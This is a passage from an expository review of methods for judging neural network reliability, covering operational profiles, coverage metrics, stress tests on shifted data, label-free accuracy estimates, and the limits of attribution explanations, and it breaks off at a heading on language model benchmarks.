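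The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the chance that a particular network is good. If a hundred developers each test a network that fails on 1% of inputs, about five of them will see 300 right answers in a row. A buyer who hears only from those five will think the networks are more reliable than they are.

The bound also depends on how the testers chose the inputs. Three hundred consecutive frames from one drive show nearly the same street, so they count as far fewer than 300 independent tests. The tests must also come from the same mix of inputs as the network will receive in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, point out that developers often depart from that mix on purpose, collecting balanced data because they want the network to do well on every class or don't yet know how people will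 use it.

### Weighting tests by use

Software engineers call the probability of each input in use the operational profile. If a share w_i of the inputs in use comes from condition i, and the network's error rate there is e_i, then

failure rate in use = Σ_i w_i × e_i

Suppose a network misreads 1% of traffic signs by day and 10% at night. Because the mix of day and night differs, the same network has an error rate of 1.9% on test data with 90% daytime pictures and 8.2% for a delivery firm that does 80% of its driving at night.

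Zhao and colleagues apply this sum to very small regions of the input space:

1. Measure the smallest distance between examples with different labels, and divide the space into cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have only one correct answer.
2. Estimate how often inputs in use will fall in each cell, with the same kind of density estimate that SelfChecker uses.
3. Sample points in each cell and count how often the network gets them wrong.
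4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

Many cells contain no labelled example. For those, the method treats the network's majority answer as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell gets a perfect score there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network has regions where it fails badly.

| Data | Error on test data | Estimated failure rate in use |
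|---|---|---|
| Points in a square (a challenge set by Siemens) | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.44% |

The gaps between the method's estimates and the test errors are a reason for caution about the method. It assumes that the available data come from the operational profile. If they do, the test error directly estimates the failure rate in use and should not be almost ten times the method's estimate, as it is for the sparse points. Cells whose labels came from the network itself may explain part of that gap. For the images, the method's estimate is higher than the test error, probably because the method also counts errors on slightly altered versions of each image. Zhao and colleagues also had to simplify the method for images, for example by examining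 only the most probable cells.

The published upper bounds may be too low as well. For the points in a square, the paper lists an estimate of 0.4891% and a variance of 0.000004. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which gives an upper bound of 0.88%. The printed bound is 0.4899%, which matches adding 1.96 times the variance itself. The other two sets of points show the same pattern. Either the bounds are wrong or the variance column actually contains standard deviations.

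The idea of an operational profile is sound, even if this way of estimating one is not yet convincing. A profile can also help testers decide which failures to look for. Much the same team, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that attack tests which ignore the profile may waste effort on inputs that rarely occur.

### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

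Nobody can test every cell, so developers want to know whether their tests have explored enough of a network's behaviour. For ordinary software they measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run, because a line that no test has run may contain a bug. But almost every input to a network runs the same lines of code, so code coverage is a poor measure of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have explored.

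*DeepXplore* (2017) counted neurons instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Each layer's activations are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a network has four neurons, and one test activates the first and second above the threshold t while another activates the second and third, coverage is 75%. In *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

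Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that unaltered test images gave a 56-layer ResNet 95% coverage at t = 0 and 1.3% at t = 0.75. Later versions of the metric divide each neuron's range of activations in training into sections and count the sections that the tests reach, or count activations outside that range.

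Surprise adequacy scores a single input by how much its activations differ from those seen in training. The distance-based version is

surprise(x) = (distance from x to the nearest training example a of the same class) / (distance from a to the nearest training example of any other class)

If these distances are 3 and 6, the surprise is 0.5. An input at a distance of 9 from the same example scores 1.5. Other versions use a density estimate or Mahalanobis distance. Surprise coverage uses the scores to measure a whole test set. It divides the range of scores into, say, 1,000 buckets and counts how many contain at least one test.

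### Does coverage track the finding of faults?

Both kinds of coverage rest on the assumption that tests which produce more varied activations will expose more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this for neuron coverage. They added a term to two standard attacks to spread activation more evenly across a layer, which raises coverage. They then generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each and correlated each set's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network. The correlation was strongly positive in only two of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, both involving the same small digit-recognition network, and it was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

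This is good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating attacks, but weaker evidence about coverage in general. An attack with two goals usually achieves less of each, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the added term to 35% at its highest weight, so some of the negative correlation may come from the compromise between the goals. In addition, "faults" here means successful attacks, not a network's mistakes on ordinary inputs.

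Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, studied ordinary mistakes. They trained 100 networks for each of four tasks and used 39 scores to sort the test inputs, aiming to put the wrongly classified ones first for people to label. They measured the average percentage of faults detected, which is about 50% for a random order. The "corrupted" sets mix ordinary inputs with damaged ones, such as blurred pictures or reviews with typing errors.

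| Score | Digits | Digits, corrupted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Film reviews | Film reviews, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 39% | 45% | 49% | 47% | 27% | 31% |
| Neurons above their training range | 51% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Surprise, distance-based | 92% | 70% | 61% | 58% | 66% | 65% |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis | 90% | 69% | 56% | 53% | 66% | 64% |
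| Maximum softmax | 98% | 88% | 71% | 69% | 74% | 69% |

Plain softmax confidence beat every coverage and surprise score in the table, and it took seconds where distance-based surprise took up to 19 minutes. Surprise adequacy finds errors, but neuron coverage mostly doesn't. Basic neuron coverage did much worse than chance on the film reviews, because more neurons were strongly active on the reviews that the networks got right. Reversing its order would have scored 73.5%, the same as softmax. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect order would score only about 85%, because those networks misclassify about 31% of the images.

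These results concern the ordering of single inputs, but coverage was meant to judge whole test sets. There is less evidence about whole test sets, but it supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that when Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated to raise coverage, the networks' quality did not improve along with coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that early successes credited to coverage more likely came from the adversarial search used to generate the tests.

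The newest critique concerns Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure that adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's inventors avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.4% below the highest.

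They also dispute the inventors' evidence that their measure works. The inventors had assumed that slightly altered images which do not fool the network make a weaker test set than the ordinary test images, and they counted it in a measure's favour if it ranked the two sets that way. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption with mutants, which are networks into which a program has deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of 101 mutants and the altered ones exposed 46. A difference of two mutants doesn't show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the inventors' assumption either. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, invented a rival measure, surprise adequacy, so they have a stake in the dispute, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

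Kim and colleagues seem right that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A single test with low coverage can trigger a bug that a broad, high-coverage set of easy tests misses. They want measures to be compared on real faults, but no comprehensive collection of such faults exists. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) reports a similar gap for surprise coverage, which researchers have studied mainly on attacked images and rarely compared with the ability to expose mutants.

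### Tests on shifted data

Evaluators can also learn about behaviour in use by changing the test data in ways that might occur in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such evaluations stress tests and describes three kinds. A stratified test compares accuracy between groups in ordinary test data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test measures average accuracy on different data. For example, ImageNet-C adds snow, blur or pixelation to ImageNet pictures at several strengths, while ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Other collections come from new hospitals or new cameras. A contrastive test changes one thing in a single input, such as the background behind a cow, and checks whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

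D'Amour and colleagues used such tests to study what they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose every cow in the training and test pictures stands on grass. One network may learn to recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass, and both get the same test score.

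Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because using the ink improves the test score, all networks trained on those pictures should share the fault. With underspecification, the fault can vary from one training run to the next.

They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same data and settings and changed only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, the larger ResNet that Minderer and colleagues had found well calibrated. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

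| Test data | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Lower contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies on pixelated pictures roughly follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 would be about ten percentage points apart, even though all 50 scored nearly the same on the ordinary test. Doing well on one type of corruption also did not reliably predict doing well on another. A developer who stress-tests one network and then retrains it with the same recipe can't assume that the new network would pass the same test.

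The size of the effect depends on the kind of shift. For the ResNet-50s, the standard deviation on ObjectNet was only 0.2 points, about twice as large as on ordinary pictures. The effect on overall accuracy also depends on the operational profile. A standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated pictures adds only about 0.02 points to the variation in overall accuracy if 1% of the pictures in use are pixelated, but over a point if half are.

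The medical results are less clear. Ten networks for diagnosing eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data than on ordinary test pictures. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the new one. Ten networks that classify skin conditions varied more than chance would easily explain on only one of the four skin types D'Amour and colleagues examined (p = 0.03). One such result in four comparisons is weak evidence, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

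### Estimating accuracy without labels

Testing a network on shifted data requires labels for that data, which operators often lack. Comparing two networks gives a lower bound on their error without labels. Whenever they give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. Pairs of the ResNet-50s disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures, so their average error on ObjectNet had to be at least 25%, and it was actually 74%. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it also covers the case where the two networks are never wrong on the same picture.

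A regularity in real data makes much better estimates possible. Miller and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for many kinds of shift, the accuracies of different networks on familiar and shifted data lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function also used in randomised smoothing, stretches the scale near 0 and 100% so that the points fit a line better. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, a is 0.842 and b is −0.216. A network that is 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 should therefore be about 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10.1. But finding a and b this way requires labels for the shifted data.

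Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rate at which pairs of networks *agree* follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Run a group of networks on labelled familiar data and on unlabelled shifted data.
2. For every pair, compute how often the two networks give the same answer on each set.
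3. Apply Φ⁻¹ to these rates and fit a line through them. If the points are not close to a line, do not trust the estimate.
4. Use that line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate of its shifted accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It gives an estimated accuracy of 81.4% for the 90% network, less than one percentage point from the value on the accuracy line. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the network being evaluated agrees with the others on the shifted data.

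The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The R² column shows how well the agreement rates fit a line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The threshold method sets a confidence level so that the share of familiar inputs above it equals the network's accuracy on those inputs. Its estimate is the share of shifted inputs above the same level. The last column uses the network's average confidence as the estimate, which works only if the network is still calibrated on the shifted data.

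| Shifted data | R² | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new collection) | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 |
| Satellite pictures | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |

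The linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data breaks down on the last two sets, where networks that are equally accurate on familiar data can differ widely on the shifted data. The agreement rates do not fit a line there either, so an operator would get a warning without labels. This is the method's main advantage, since the confidence-based methods give no such warning.

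However, the warning can fail. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement rates fit a line almost perfectly, but its slope is 0.839, while the slope for accuracy is 0.768. An operator would have trusted an estimate that was almost four points off on average. The method also works only for neural networks, because the two lines have different slopes for other classifiers, such as random forests.

The method also needs several networks. Baek and colleagues show that snapshots saved during a single training run can replace them, but the average error then rises to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1. Their results date from 2022 and come almost entirely from image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about newer kinds of network.

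Label-free estimates cannot detect every loss of accuracy. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answers changes. Suppose doctors lower the threshold for diagnosing a disease. The scans look the same as before, so the networks give the same answers and agree with each other as often as they did. The estimates therefore stay the same even though the true accuracy has fallen.

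### Would these methods pass the same networks?

Label-free estimates and labelled tests on shifted data estimate the same quantity, so the table above compares their values directly. If the pass mark is 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, where the average error is about one point, the two methods will usually agree on whether a network passes, except when it is close to the mark. On the cancer tissue, where the average error is over five points, they will disagree about many more networks.

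Agreement on which network is best is harder to establish. Baek and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.995 between estimated and true accuracy, but this comes from one ResNet-18 tested on many corruptions. It shows that the method can rank corruptions by how much they reduce a network's accuracy, but not that it can rank similar networks by their accuracy under a given corruption.

The 50 ResNet-50s would be a hard test of that. The simplest version of the method uses only each network's accuracy on familiar pictures and a line shared by all the networks. It would therefore give all 50 nearly the same estimate on pixelated pictures and pass or fail them together, whereas a test with labelled pictures would separate them. ALine-D might do better because it uses each network's own agreement with the others, but neither paper reports testing it on such a group.

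The result from the 50 networks, whose familiar accuracy did not predict their accuracy on corrupted pictures, is consistent with the straight line. The line describes networks with a wide range of accuracies. For networks with almost the same familiar accuracy, it predicts almost the same shifted accuracy, so the remaining differences between them are scatter around the line. Familiar accuracy can therefore help distinguish a weak network from a strong one, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two strong ones.

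A network cannot pass or fail on coverage in the same sense, because coverage describes the tests. The three digit-recognition networks in *DeepXplore* had very different coverage on the same images, but that does not show which of them makes fewer mistakes. A developer could still require a minimum coverage before accepting a test result. Researchers could find out whether this helps by comparing how networks that passed high-coverage tests and networks that passed low-coverage tests perform on shifted data, but none of the coverage studies described here does so. Weiss and Tonella had 100 networks per task and could have made a related comparison between each network's coverage and its accuracy on corrupted data, but they used the networks to rank inputs.

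## Explanations as evidence that a network uses the right features

As the example of cows on grass showed, a good test score does not reveal which features a network uses. Explanations seem to offer a way round this. An attribution method gives each pixel, word or table column a score for its influence on an answer, and for images developers usually draw the scores as a heatmap. A heatmap that covers the cow looks like a reason to rely on the network. That reasoning has two premises:

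1. A network is reliable if it bases its answers on features that are relevant to the task.
2. Attributions show which features a network uses.

### Do relevant features make a network reliable?

The best support for the first premise comes from networks that used the wrong features. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed) describes networks that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token that radiologists had placed in the image. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, the networks still separated sick patients from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.773, but they did not generalise to hospitals outside the training data.

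This shows that irrelevant features can make a network fail in a new place, but it does not establish the premise that relevant features make a network succeed. A network can base its prediction on the lungs and still be wrong. Good attributions could therefore rule out at most one cause of failure, and users would still need to measure accuracy.

### Why methods give different scores

The second premise treats "the features a network uses" as one thing, but attribution methods measure several. For a network f and an input x, three common scores for feature i are:

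- **Gradient:** ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly.
- **Occlusion,** a perturbation method: f(x) minus the output after replacing x_i with a neutral value, called the baseline.
- **Shapley value:** start with every feature at its baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i switches. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

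Here is a constructed example. A small network rates loan applicants for risk using two agencies' risk ratings, a and b, and the number of missed payments, c:

f = max(a, b) + 0.1c

One applicant has a = 1, b = 0.9 and c = 3, so the risk score is 1.3. All baselines are zero. The gradient for b is zero because a is the larger rating. Occluding a lowers the score by only 0.1, because b is then the larger rating. The Shapley value of a is 0.55, because a adds 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before b and 0.1 in the other half.

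| Method | First rating (a) | Second rating (b) | Missed payments (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The first three methods rank the features in three different orders, although each ranking is calculated correctly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the change in each feature. Its scores add up to 1.3, as the Shapley values do, yet the two methods differ on whether the network uses the second rating. Four of the five methods would lead a regulator to conclude that it doesn't, although the network would switch to that rating for any applicant whose first rating was lower.

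### Six methods on one network

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanations disagree in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 had encountered explanations that disagreed about the same prediction, and 24 said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. They counted explanations as disagreeing when the top features differed, the order of those features differed, or a feature counted for the answer in one explanation and against it in another.

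Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to networks for tables, text and images. Four were gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The other two were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

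On COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each picture and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

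Some of the apparent agreement between explanation methods is due to chance. For COMPAS, one measure was the share of the top five features that two methods had in common. The dataset has only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% on average, and moderately high values on this measure are weak evidence that the methods agree.

On the tables, the methods disagreed much as the loan example would suggest. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This supports the view that disagreement is harmless as long as users know what each method measures. That is true in the loan example, where anyone who knows the definitions can see why the scores differ.

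In practice the reply has two weaknesses. Users usually want to know something broader than any one method measures, such as whether a network relies on race, and they cannot tell from the definitions which method to believe. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition defeats the purpose, because a user who rejects surprising explanations cannot learn from them that a network relies on an unexpected shortcut.

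Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two measured how well each explanation matched the network.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, and lets developers set the amount of disagreement. This may help if the training makes networks simpler. But agreement that developers have trained for is no longer an independent check on the explanations.

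### Retrained networks

Explanations can also differ because the networks do. Watson and colleagues trained networks repeatedly with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, the order of the examples or the dropout rate. They explained each network's answers with SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, and with integrated gradients. Then they trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If M is that classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the explanations is

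C = 1 − average of 2|M − 0.5|

A classifier that can only guess gives a consistency of 1, and one that is always right gives 0.

| Network | Task | Accuracy | Consistency, SHAP | Consistency, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0 | not reported |
| Small convolutional network | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Fluid in the lungs, from X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
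| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 | not reported |

Watson and colleagues conclude that retrained networks learn different features, which fits what D'Amour and colleagues found when they stress-tested 50 copies of one network. However, the measure exaggerates small differences. If a pixel in the corner always scored 0.01 under one network and 0 under the other, the classifier could always identify which network produced a heatmap, and consistency would be 0 even if the heatmaps looked identical. The support vector machine used for comparison, an older kind of classifier, also has an advantage, because its training problem has essentially one solution whatever the random seed. The result does establish that an explanation applies only to one set of weights, so a hospital that approves a network because of its heatmaps has to check them again after every retraining.

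### Can a smaller model stand in for a larger one?

Rai and colleagues asked a similar question about models of different sizes. Engineers often replace a large language model with a smaller one from the same family because the smaller one is cheaper to run and nearly as accurate. Rai and colleagues call two models trust-equivalent if they rely on the same input features and have the same relationship between confidence and accuracy. They fine-tuned three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another (inference) and whether two questions mean the same thing (paraphrase).

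To compare features, they took the three most influential words for each model and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists. One shared word gives 0.2 and two give 0.5. Two lists of three words picked at random from a 25-word input, the average length, would give about 0.075. They repeated the test on BERT, an older family of language models.

| Models | Task | Overlap by LIME | Overlap by SHAP |
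|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B and 13B | Inference | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2 70B and 7B | Inference | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2 70B and 7B | Paraphrase | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| BERT-Base and DistilBERT | Paraphrase | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| BERT-Base and BERT-Tiny | Paraphrase | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Overlap was generally low, but the amount depended on the explanation method. BERT-Tiny relies on almost entirely different words from BERT-Base according to SHAP, but under LIME it appears about as similar to BERT-Base as the much larger DistilBERT does. No pair of Vision Transformers overlapped by more than 0.21 on the ten most important of 196 image patches, compared with about 0.03 for patches chosen at random.

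Rai and colleagues attribute the low overlap to model size, but they do not report the overlap between two separately trained models of the same size. Watson and colleagues' results suggest that this overlap could also be low. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the mismatch comes from shrinking the model and how much from training a new one.

The calibration results have less of this problem because some of the gaps are very large. When asked to state its confidence in words on the inference task, the 70B model averaged 90% and was right 91% of the time, while the 7B model averaged 99% and was right 85%. But the 7B model's softmax confidence was better calibrated on the same task, with an ECE of 0.013 against 0.110 for the 70B model. On the paraphrase task, the 70B model had the lower ECE, 0.005 against 0.014. An engineer who swaps the models would therefore need to recheck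 calibration for the kind of confidence the system uses and the task it performs.

### Sanity checks

Each method discussed so far might correctly measure what it is meant to measure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the more basic question of whether the explanations depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

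The plain gradient changed a lot in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU and produces clean, attractive pictures, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the network.

After randomisation, the heatmaps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of the scores had become unrelated to the original ones. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the gradient is. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero for any network.

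Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that these checks can mislead when a picture contains only one object, because the right heatmap for a trained network and the heatmap for a random one may both cover that object. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps did change with the weights, and they highlighted the correct half.

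*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. First, a heatmap of random dots explains nothing but gets an excellent score, because it differs completely each time. Gradients in ReLU networks are also noisy. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a correct heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

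Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation, which fails the checks, was much better than the plain gradient at finding regions that changed the network's output when blurred. This may be because edges affect the output of almost any image network, so a method that mostly recovers edges can find influential regions without depending much on the weights.

None of these critics disputes that a useful explanation must depend on the network. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) reran the check on eight image collections and randomised all the weights, which avoids the problem with intact lower layers. Guided Backpropagation failed on all eight. XRAI, a method that scores regions, passed on handwritten digits, as its developers had reported, but failed on other collections. A failure is therefore a good reason to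 distrust a method on that kind of data, but a pass is only weak evidence in its favour. Researchers still sometimes read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a new design and takes low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but random dots would also have produced low similarity.

### Measures of explanation quality

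If explanation methods disagree, it would help to evaluate them and use the best one. Nobody has the correct heatmap for a real network, so researchers measure a proxy, most often faithfulness. Pixel Flipping, for example, blackens the pixels with the highest scores in the heatmap, a few at a time, and records how quickly the network's probability for its original answer falls. A fast fall is supposed to mean that the method found the pixels that mattered.

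*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, applied 14 quality measures to nine attribution methods and to three dummy heatmaps that do not depend on the network: random dots, an edge detector, and a blob in the middle of the picture. The study used 2,000 ImageNet pictures with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a third, and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's coefficient.

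No two faithfulness measures agreed significantly on all three networks. Pixel Flipping's rankings also depended on the replacement colour, with correlations below 0.2 between the rankings for some pairs of colours. For Selectivity, which replaces patches, the correlations stayed above 0.85. No faithfulness measure consistently ranked all three dummies low. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity both gave the random dots a good rank with the ResNet-50 networks, and another measure ranked the blob first on one dataset and last on another.

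One problem with replacing pixels is that it creates pictures unlike any in the training data, so the probability the network assigns may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the relevant pixels are gone. Measures of robustness, which check whether the heatmap stays the same when the picture changes slightly, avoid this problem, but a heatmap that shows the same blob for every picture also scores well on them.

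Gevaert and colleagues likewise found mostly low correlations between different measures, using more methods and datasets. But changing how pixels are replaced made less difference in their study, where versions of the same measure had correlations between 0.54 and 0.92 on ImageNet. The two results are compatible because Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores across pictures, one method at a time, while Stassin and colleagues correlated the rankings of methods. Two versions of a measure can give high scores to the same pictures but rank the methods differently.

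The best method also changed with the data. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, is a slower relative of the DeepLIFT method. It beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of ImageNet pictures by most measures, but lost on most pictures of handwritten digits by almost every measure. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise testing methods on the data in question. That is sensible, but it leaves open which quality measure a user should believe when the measures conflict.

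### Can people find a planted shortcut?

A more direct test is to give a network a known fault and see whether explanations reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class, so that the network learned to use it. To confirm this, they added the mark to pictures the network assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They kept networks in which more than 85% switched and compared them with normal networks, in which fewer than 10% did.

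Attributions picked out the tag and the stripes when the testers knew what to look for and used pictures that contained the mark. They were less effective for the blurred background. They also highlighted the mark for normal networks that did not rely on it. On pictures without the mark, which may be all that a user has, the explanations did not reliably distinguish faulty networks from normal ones.

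About 200 participants, roughly half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and some saw only the network's answers. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts did not detect them with any of the explanations. Among those who had been warned, only a concept method, which measures how strongly an answer depends on an idea the user names in advance, such as "stripes", helped, and only when the shortcut was a visible mark.

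*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing explainers of every type on this task. But the score may detect differences between explanations that people would miss when looking at heatmaps, and it is people who have to decide whether to use the network.

In one famous success for attributions, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Snow is visible and easy to name, so this fits the finding that attributions work best for shortcuts people can see and already suspect. But a user who suspects a shortcut hardly needs a heatmap. They can measure the network's dependence on it directly, for example by pasting the hospital tag onto a few hundred X-rays and counting the changed answers, as Adebayo and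 colleagues did to check their own networks. Attributions would be most valuable for suggesting shortcuts that nobody had thought of, but in these experiments they were least effective for that.

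## Language models: what trust benchmarks measure

Adebayo and colleagues could check whether a network relied on a hospital tag by adding the tag to X-rays and counting the answers that changed. Counting is easy when every answer comes from a fixed list of classes. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so someone has to decide whether two answers differ in meaning and whether either is right.

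The network in a language model is still a kind of classifier. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. But a reply can take hundreds of these steps, and nobody can list all the possible replies in advance.

### Scoring text and actions

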